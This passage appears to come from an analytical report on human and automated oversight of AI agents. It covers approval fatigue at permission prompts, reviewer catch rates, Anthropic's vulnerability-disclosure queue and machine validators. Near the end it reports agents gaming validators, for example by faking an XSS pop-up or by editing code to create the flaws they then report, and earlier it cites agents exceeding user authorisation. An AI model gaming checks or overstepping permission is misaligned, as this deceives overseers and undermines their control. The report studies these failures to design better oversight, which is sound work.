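Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed were probably harder for people too. The 5% rate is based on only six commands, but operators still can't assume that the testers' overall rate of 13.6% applies to the dangerous commands a classifier lets through.

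Testers also got worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of the testers' decline may be a selection effect, since those who approved quickly would have reached more prompts. Approval fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even before they had much time to tire.

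### Approval fatigue in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of their permission prompts, and they often avoid the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either run Claude Code with permission checks off or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed every action without prompts. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the user's files. Most of the 105 cases therefore did not result from users reading prompts carelessly.

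Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that people may repeatedly approve the same request because they are tired of being asked, not because they want it allowed. This is a good reason not to let software turn repeated approvals into a standing approval.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automated review in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

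This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence. The percentages describe flagged sessions, so they do not show how often serious harm happens overall. Users also had to opt in to automated review at the time, and those who did may have been doing different work from those who kept the prompts.

### Do these results apply to releases?

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making automated review the default. But Willison, who does not work for the company, found it easy to believe that constant prompts lead people to approve without thinking.

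The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. Someone protecting their own files might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a reviewer who blocks everything catches every threat. Anthropic's article on the study doesn't include how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that its classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded what the user authorised.

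The biggest difference between the study and an approval gate is that the testers judged single commands, not finished work, and the same person may treat these very differently. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they also often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

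People also review better when reviewing is their only task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. Over a scripted day, the assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

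They were strictest about the action that most resembled a release. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. This is encouraging for approval gates, but it is much easier to see why someone might not want to announce a trip than to find a mistake in a technical report.

The catch rate was similar in a browser game where players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, analyses 409,000 of their decisions. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of commands that reached outside the task, for example to read stored passwords.

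Harmful commands with familiar names fooled players most often. Almost 65% of players approved "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, even though the log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside address. Many players who caught threats also refused too many safe commands. Only 20.8% of players stopped every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

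Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice problems with an AI agent while they are busy with something else. They gave 303 participants ordinary tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate, and an agent they had secretly compromised. Participants who had seen only a notice at the start realized something was wrong 8.6% of the time. An alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious raised this to 25%.

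| Study | What people could catch | Was judging the agent their main task? | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command in a coding session | No | 13.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Signs that someone had compromised the agent | No | 8.6% to 25% |
| Yan | An assistant's unrequested actions | Yes | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | Threats among an agent's commands | Yes | About 66% |

These studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. More than a third of the actions were bad in both Yan's study and the game, and people probably check more carefully when they keep finding problems. Bad outputs may be much rarer at a real approval gate, so a catch rate of 60% could be optimistic even for a reviewer with no other duties.

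### Checking finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what happens at an approval step. Thirty-six participants used a coding agent to build six small Python features and handed off each one when they were satisfied with it. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, test it with their own examples or question the agent.

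Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). The rate varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the type of error can matter as much as the reviewer. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an operator learns little by asking reviewers how sure they are.

Passing tests may make reviewers less likely to catch bad outputs. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. Reviewers at an approval gate could treat a successful validator run the same way.

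An agent's account of its work can also mislead reviewers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant who ordered a pizza believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the shopping cart when there were only two.

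The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A reviewer should therefore look at the cart before reading the agent's explanation.

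### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Researchers were studying inattentive supervisors long before AI agents existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of automation". *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises it this way: automation takes over the routine work and leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected. Doing the routine work had also helped people keep the skills they need when something goes wrong.

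Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to people who oversee AI agents. These people usually have their own work to do while also following a long, fast stream of the agent's actions. Most of those actions are fine, so approving quickly usually turns out well and becomes a habit. They also do less of the underlying work themselves and gradually lose the knowledge needed to recognise a mistake. Developers may then train new models on these approvals, which would reward outputs for being easy to approve.

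The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's testers became less attentive within a session. Some of the closest evidence for the loss of skill over months or years comes from medicine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates in colonoscopies without AI fell after their clinics introduced AI assistance. The study compared rates before and after the introduction, so something else may also have changed. Mitchell and colleagues present the effect on training as a possible feedback loop but do not show that it has happened.

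One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. The evidence on adaptation is mixed. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing hidden defects. But Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Those users may have learned where their attention is useful.

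Mitchell and colleagues argue that better displays and logs are necessary but not enough, because a tired or deskilled reviewer will not make good use of them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results partly support this, since the new display they tested saved time without making people much more accurate.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that people often cannot provide the oversight that laws and policies require of them. As a result, Green argues, these requirements can make a flawed system seem acceptable and shift blame to whoever was supposed to catch its errors. Green would require institutions to show that human oversight works before relying on it. Mitchell and colleagues cite Green when they complain that official frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone can do it.

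Green's criticism applies to any operator that advertises human approval without measuring how many bad outputs the reviewers catch. It is a less persuasive reason to remove the reviewers. Green was writing about government algorithms, and a person who cannot reliably judge an algorithm's prediction may still notice that a confidential report is about to go to a public mailing list.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

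Asking people for fewer decisions, the obvious response to approval fatigue, saves time, but there is little evidence that it improves judgement. Yan tested it with a second group of 44 people. An AI model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the reviewers, including all seven unrequested ones. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the people who decided on all 18 actions.

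A third group, of 35 people, wrote their own rules in advance, choosing whether the assistant should always, never or only with permission do things like spend money. They saw about 11 prompts each and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had mostly chosen to be asked for permission, but they approved two-thirds of those requests.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a simulation in which fewer prompts helped only if the remaining prompts were the ones that mattered. Yan's second group received exactly those prompts and still approved almost half of the unrequested actions. Some people may have approved the $12 travel insurance because they thought it was worth buying. A short session with ten prompts instead of 18 is also a weak test of fatigue, so fewer prompts might help more over a full working day.

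Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject permission prompts, which may mean that people pay more attention to bigger decisions. But Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were bad, or how many bad plans users accepted.

The evidence for expert reviewers is more favorable. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 16.7% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but differences this large could determine whether review is worthwhile. In the invented example from the cost test, review had to catch about 42% of bad reports to justify its cost. Assuming both groups cost the same, advanced programmers would meet that threshold and intermediate programmers would narrowly miss it.

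Subject expertise does not necessarily help reviewers notice a compromised agent. Li and colleagues found that technical professionals noticed the attacks no more often than other participants. If prompt injection is the main worry, reviewers need to check where the output is going and what it contains, even when the work looks competent.

Reviewers could also record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. They draw on earlier research into AI advice, and note that people may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. They do not test the method on agents' findings, but it would suit cases like the reports to curl, where most of the bugs were real and the agent overrated their importance. A reviewer could run the reproducer and decide how serious the flaw is before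 reading the agent's report.

Rotation and enforced breaks are sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them directly with agents. Anthropic's results suggest that even if a break had made every tester as alert as at the start of a session, they would still have caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Rotation is therefore more useful for maintaining a good reviewer's performance than for fixing a badly designed check.

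Operators can also plant known errors among the outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. Some indirect evidence suggests this would improve attention. Halfway through the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants learned how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 27.8% of hidden defects before this feedback and 51.4% after it, although practice may explain part of the gain.

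Any extra alertness after seeing an agent fail may be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that planting an error once a month would do little to keep reviewers alert.

Planted errors also directly measure a reviewer's catch rate. The gate has to recognise them and hold them even if the reviewer approves them, or the operator will send out its own fake reports. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results to judge performance.

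Twenty planted errors can be too few to give a useful estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so the operator in the invented example couldn't tell whether the reviewer was above the break-even rate of 42%. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%, which is entirely above the break-even rate.

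## How much does human review slow things down?

Even a quick check can delay a report for years if thousands of others are ahead of it. Anthropic publishes how many findings have reached each stage of its programme for finding flaws in open-source software, and most are still waiting for a human reviewer. But confirmed findings also wait for someone to report them, and reported flaws wait for a fix, so faster review alone would probably not get many more flaws fixed.

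### Two routes to a maintainer

Anthropic's models add each suspected flaw to a list of candidates. Anthropic sends some candidates to outside security firms, each to one of six. The firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and how serious, and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic reports other candidates directly, without that independent check. In May 2026, it did so only when maintainers asked, but its November description omits that limit.

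The table compares Anthropic's counts on two dates, 164 days apart.

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | 8.5 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 | 13 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they had reviewed by November. Anthropic calls human review and triage (sorting the real and urgent findings from the rest) the "rate limiting step".

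### How long is the queue?

On November 2, the firms still had 31,590 candidates to review. At their rate of 27 a day, that would take a little over three years, even if Claude found nothing more. But Claude was adding about 91 a day, so the queue grew by about 64 a day. To stop it growing, the firms would have had to review candidates more than three times as fast.

Garrity (2026), a VulnCheck researcher, estimated in June that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). The estimate was based on the rate at which Anthropic was sending reports by both routes, so it measured something slightly different.

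The three-year figure is rough because the dashboard's scope changed. In May it covered only Claude Mythos Preview. By November it also included other Claude models and findings going back to November 2025, so some of the candidates that look new may be old ones that Anthropic had not counted before. The growth was also uneven. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the total at more than 29,000 on October 8, so up to 9,000 candidates were added in the next 25 days.

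Findings that Anthropic reports directly also skip this queue. Even if the firms had reviewed none of the 3,225 findings reported this way, and never needed to, reviewing the rest would still take them nearly three years.

However, Anthropic gives priority to the candidates that look most serious. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for finding flaws in critical software, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates in May (27%) as high or critical severity. If the same share held for later candidates, about 25 serious ones arrived each day, slightly fewer than the 27 candidates a day that the firms reviewed. The reviewers may therefore be keeping up with the serious candidates while most of the others wait indefinitely.

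How much human review slows things down depends on how well the model rates its own findings. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the candidates that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. Maintainers' ratings were lower still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity levels and the maintainers put 51.3% there.

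A dangerous flaw that the model underrates could wait in the queue for years, which is worse than wasting some of a reviewer's time on an overrated one. These figures don't show how often the model underrates flaws, because they mostly cover findings it had already rated as serious.

### Confirmed findings wait too

By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by the reviewed route. The gap of 4,147 was more than three times the gap in May. Some of the remaining findings may never need a report, because the firms count a flaw as real even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. But Anthropic says many confirmed bugs remain unreported because of limited capacity.

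The firms confirmed about 26 findings a day, but about 8.5 a day went out. If Anthropic had doubled the number of reviewers and changed nothing else, most of the extra confirmed findings would have joined this second queue, waiting to go out.

Some of the delay is deliberate. Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were severely short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they would have time to design fixes. High and critical flaws took two weeks on average to patch.

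Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws by November, or 12%. In May, Anthropic said the patch count was low because many reports were recent, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to an already overloaded system. The first reason explained much less by November, when all 1,596 reports from the May count were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from the May count, more than 900 of those flaws would still have been open. The true number could be lower, because Anthropic may have missed some patches and later removed some reports from its count as duplicates.

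Organisations that scan their own software fix flaws much faster. Business customers using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to customers fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

The difference in the number of findings is even larger. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July. Anthropic identified another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. Many large companies contributed to the first figure, so the comparison is unfair to Anthropic. But those companies were also checking their findings, and they did not have to send each one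 to an outsider and wait for an answer.

An operator can reduce the work for the people who receive the findings. Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes scans based on each project's threat model, a statement of which attacks the software is meant to withstand. Maintainers could then leave out findings outside the model, and each remaining finding came with a separately reviewed draft patch. This added a check before the handover, but it probably saved time overall by sparing the maintainers work.

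### VulnCheck's criticism

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, VulnCheck considers the small number of fixes a failure of the whole programme. It counts 442 CVEs (public identifiers for security flaws) that it could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. In Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report, only 217 were marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. The number of candidates had grown by nearly 12,000 over the same period.

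The ledger's 217 fixes are far fewer than the dashboard's 629 patches. Garrity found a similar mismatch in September, when the figures were 202 and 421. Anthropic withholds most details of a finding until its disclosure window closes, which may explain some of the difference. By either count, most of the flaws Anthropic reported remain unfixed.

Garrity's argument about duplicates is weaker. The ledger had 1,654 of them in November, up from two in September, and Garrity took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But a "duplicate" in the ledger is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic also counts duplicates as real, so they don't contradict the 94.2% true positive rate, though Garrity suspected they did. Because of the duplicates, the firms may have confirmed fewer distinct flaws than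 the rate suggests.

Without review, maintainers can receive many duplicate reports. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything in bulk. The November dashboard showed only 3,225 direct reports, after Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates and some reports it had withdrawn. If both figures cover the same reports, about a third were duplicates or had been withdrawn. A reviewer who compared each report with those already sent could have caught many of the duplicates.

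Outsiders can't settle most of these questions. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought something about the data was "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unfixed flaws, but withholding them prevents outsiders from checking how well its reviewers are doing until long afterwards.

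### When the recipient waives the check

Some recipients would rather get findings early than wait for them to be checked. Early in 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Mozilla's web browser, Firefox. According to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the model reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. One researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine, and two more confirmed it. By the time the researchers had submitted that single report, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

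Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one, even if Anthropic wasn't sure that every crash mattered for security. Anthropic eventually submitted 112 reports, from which Mozilla identified 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Although about four in five reports did not lead to a recognised vulnerability, Mozilla fixed most of the issues in its next release.

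Although no person had validated the reports, Mozilla's team said that the small test cases, detailed demonstrations and suggested patches helped it trust them. Mozilla also explained which kinds of finding it wanted, and Anthropic adjusted what it sent. A volunteer with three hours a week for a project would have had much more trouble handling 112 reports in such a short time.

A recipient can waive a check that protects its own time, but it cannot waive one that protects its users. Mozilla agreed to receive unvalidated reports privately, but this did not give Anthropic permission to publish them. An operator can therefore skip the human accuracy check for a recipient that agrees, and still require a person to approve any public release.

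Anthropic has since turned this kind of waiver into a service, OSS Scanner, which sends maintainers who sign up reports that no person has reviewed. The company skips the review because it considers human validation a bottleneck, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). The service is for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time for more. Maintainers can pause the reports or go back to receiving only reviewed ones.

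Security testers assessed 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, said that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those written by people and sometimes better.

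Curl's maintainers had a more mixed experience. On November 9, VulnCheck reported that they had decided that 19 of 34 published findings were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine. Stenberg later counted only five vulnerabilities among all 45 findings. The maintainers were judging findings of every severity by their own project's standards, which may explain much of the difference. For the same reason, a maintainer should not expect everything the scanner sends to match the results of the 97-finding test.

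### Paced reports and shorter deadlines

Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic aims to send human-reviewed reports no faster than maintainers can handle them, and to agree on a pace before submitting large numbers to one project. This pacing does not apply to flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

By November, 63% of the reports that maintainers had received had not gone through the outside firms. This does not prove that Anthropic broke its promise, because many maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, Anthropic's own staff may have looked at some of the others, and Anthropic promised only that reports would "generally" reflect human review. But a maintainer who read only the policy would probably not guess that most reports lacked an independent check.

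The shorter deadlines that take effect in January 2027 will give maintainers less time after they receive a report. Anthropic's old 90-day limit was based on the assumptions that people fixed flaws at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "neither assumption holds today". Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, gave similar reasons for cutting its limit from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

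These limits start when the maintainers receive the report, so they do not cover the time a finding waits for the finder's own review. A serious flaw could wait six months for one of Anthropic's reviewers, and the maintainers would then have 30 days to fix it. The wait for review is also dangerous if another model is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. An operator that sets deadlines for recipients should therefore set one for its own reviewers. When a finding passes that deadline, the operator could assign another reviewer or ask the maintainers whether they want the report before it has been checked.

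Reports from the OSS Scanner have no deadline, because the policy covers only findings that a person has reviewed. If Anthropic later validates a report, the deadline may run from the day it tells the maintainers so. Skipping review gets the report to maintainers sooner but puts less pressure on them to act.

It is unclear how many projects can meet a 30-day limit. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports security researcher Marcus Hutchins's warning that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had fixed every bug her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31.

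That contrasts sharply with the 12% of Anthropic's reported flaws that maintainers had patched. Project Zero probably sends each project far fewer reports, and it has long experience choosing which flaws matter. Its record suggests that volunteers can work quickly when they receive a few important reports from a source they trust, which is a good reason to select reports carefully before sending them. Anthropic has already had difficulty holding to its own deadlines. When it announced the shorter deadlines, it also gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that had passed the existing 90-day limit.

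### How quickly attackers act

Attackers can now turn a known flaw into a working attack quickly. In the Firefox project, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaws it had found. The model succeeded in only two cases, in a test environment without some of the browser's normal defences. According to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Mythos Preview later turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for roughly $2,000 each.

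Those exploits started from flaws that were already public. A candidate in Anthropic's private queue is safer, because an attacker has to find it independently. Independent discovery does sometimes happen, as Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Whoever patched them was presumably a defender, but an attacker with a similar tool could have found them too. In November, Google's threat researchers reported finding a server hosting an attacker's system for researching flaws and turning them into exploits.

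VulnCheck had evidence that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it attributed to Anthropic, or 0.45%. This is some reassurance about the typical flaw, but the count leaves out anything still in the queue. An attack using one of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates would not be counted until somebody recognised the flaw and gave it an identifier.

The cost test gives very different results for an hour's check and a long queue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers have a 0.5% chance per year of finding and exploiting an unreported flaw, and that this would cause $1 million of damage. An hour's delay would then cost about 57 cents on average, far less than the reviewer's pay, while a three-year wait would cost about $15,000. For a flaw like that, paying for a prompt review would be sensible, and sending the report unchecked to a willing maintainer would be better than leaving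 it in the queue for years.

### Does automatic approval increase output?

Permission prompts delay an agent partway through its task. When it stops to ask whether it may run a command, all the work that depends on that command stops too. If it asks at midnight, it may do nothing until morning. At Nuro, where automated review replaces most prompts, agents work on research overnight and have code changes ready for the engineers by morning. An approval gate at the end of the work would not have slowed those agents during the night.

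Anthropic says that, among business customers who have adopted automated review, the people using it ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can examine before accepting them. The figure is plausible, but it is weak evidence that removing approval prompts caused the whole increase. Customers chose whether to adopt automated review, and those who did may already have been heavier users or had work that suited long unattended runs. Counting pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality, and an agent can easily split one change into several.

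Automated review also interrupts work. At Gusto, another customer, it blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. In most of these cases Claude looks for another way to continue, so the block may not disrupt the user much, but the agent still loses some time.

Even if the 25% is accurate, it measures how much work reaches the people who review the finished code. Suppose those reviewers already spend 80% of their available time on pull requests. If 25% more arrive and each takes as long as before, the reviewers will have no spare time, and any busy week will leave a backlog they can't clear. The delay would move from the permission prompts to final review, unless the team also hired reviewers or found some pull requests that could safely skip their review.

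## Which checks can be left to machines?

Before releasing a finding, someone has to decide whether it is true, whether it is safe to release, and whether to release it at this time and in this place. Machines can often determine whether a finding is true, and they can stop many unsafe releases. They are much less useful for the third decision, which depends on what other people have agreed to and who will be accountable for the result.

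### Testing whether a flaw is real

Asking a second AI model whether a reported flaw is real tends to fail, and XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt explains why in his 2025 conference talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*. Suppose a medical test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test correctly flags 99 of the 100 who are ill but also flags about 10,000 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Real flaws are rare too, so a model that is wrong in one of every hundred places it checks will produce mostly false reports.

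XBOW's solution was to demand evidence and check it with ordinary code. Before the agent attacks, XBOW hides a long random value somewhere an attacker should not be able to reach, such as a file on the server or another user's private profile. The agent can't realistically guess the value, and the validator accepts a claimed break-in only if the agent returns it, however persuasive the report is.

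XBOW cannot plant anything on somebody else's live website, so it requires other evidence. If the agent claims that it can insert commands into the site's database, it must give the validator two requests, one that makes the database pause for one second and another for five. The validator sends both requests itself and measures the difference in response time.

Stricter evidence requirements reduce false alarms but cause more real flaws to be missed. Suppose an agent claims that an attacker can read any file on a server. The validator could require a web request that returns the server's standard list of user accounts, which is easy to supply. Or it could require a program that can fetch any file from the server by name, which is harder to fake. An operator that reports to volunteers should probably choose the stricter test, while one that scans its own software may prefer to investigate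 a few extra false alarms.

Agents also find ways to cheat. One XBOW validator tested whether a flaw let an attacker run a script in a visitor's browser. It opened a web address and waited for a pop-up message. The designers had forgotten to restrict the type of address, so an agent supplied one that was itself a script for showing the message. Checks that require the agent to retrieve a random value are harder to cheat, but if operators leave default passwords unchanged, the agent can log in as the administrator and collect the value.

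A check can mislead even when an agent passes it without cheating. Many home storage devices let their web app read every file by design, so retrieving a hidden file from one doesn't prove a flaw. Dolan-Gavitt also considers flaws in an application's business rules hard to validate automatically, because software can't easily determine what the rules should have been.

Ordinary software tests have similar limits. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), 6,973 proposed changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites, had passed their tests, but 1,162 of them (16.7%) were rejected under a stricter set of verdicts.

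### Agents that try to refute findings

Models have improved since Dolan-Gavitt's talk, and some operators now use them as validators alongside ordinary code. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes how it searches its own software for flaws in *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026). An agent that suspects a flaw must first say who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses. This rules out empty findings, such as the claim that someone with permission to change a database can change it. Ordinary code then checks that the files the agent cites exist, and a second agent, which can't file findings of its own, tries to disprove the finding.

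Cloudflare also requires each confirmed finding to have a demonstration that works on the original code. It added this rule because agents would edit a program to make their attack succeed and then report the flaw they had just created.

By June 2026 the system had produced 20,799 candidates, of which 12,057 passed this stage. The others had been refuted, identified as duplicates or sent elsewhere, or were still waiting for someone to reproduce them. A different model then examined those that passed, together with findings from another system, 13,841 in all. It removed 5,442 duplicates and set aside 1,154 that were low-risk or filed against the wrong code, which left 7,245 for Cloudflare's engineers.

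These figures show how much work the machines saved, but not how many real flaws they wrongly rejected. Cloudflare doesn't claim to know, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a large codebase, and new scans keep finding more. The share of candidates that the validator rejected fell from 40% to 11%. Cloudflare attributes the drop to giving the agents better background information, though a more lenient validator would also have lowered it.

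Cloudflare still requires a person to review every automated fix before it is merged into the main code. Its system sends findings to the company's own engineers, who can check how the software is used and correct a mistaken finding without bothering anyone outside the company.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics has the strongest automated check on truth. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles made up of many small constraints. If it is true, no efficient method can reliably distinguish puzzles in which almost all constraints can be met from those in which hardly any can, unless a whole class of famously hard problems is easy. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*,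 counts 475 files in the Lean version of the proof, which also proves several earlier theorems that the argument needs.

A reviewer doesn't have to follow the argument through those files, because Lean determines whether the proof is valid. But Lean checks the proof only against the statement someone has written down, so it would also accept a valid proof of an easier statement. Xie's survey therefore records separately whether each formal statement matches the claim. Xie judged that the statement of the Unique Games Conjecture does, without running the Lean code, since comparing two statements is separate from checking a proof.

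*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem that required one constant to work in every case. The Lean version was weaker because it let the constant change from case to case. A project can also run without errors while a theorem depends on "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof. Software can trace those markers mechanically. Venturim and colleagues used AI models to compare the Lean statements with the originals, and the models helped classify about 92% of 98 definitions and theorems correctly. They advise having a person confirm any result that their software reports as fully formalised.

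In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), agents wrote all the Lean code for a theorem behind a landmark result in quantum computing. The research team and one of the original paper's authors then checked the main statement and every definition it relied on. This takes far less reading than checking the whole proof, but the reader has to know what the theorem was supposed to say.

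Experts can disagree even about whether a machine-checked proof addresses the right problem. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a strict mathematical sense. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They were satisfied that it did, although they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. A critical blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the official description of the prize problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. Running Lean again would not resolve this dispute over what the prize problem requires.

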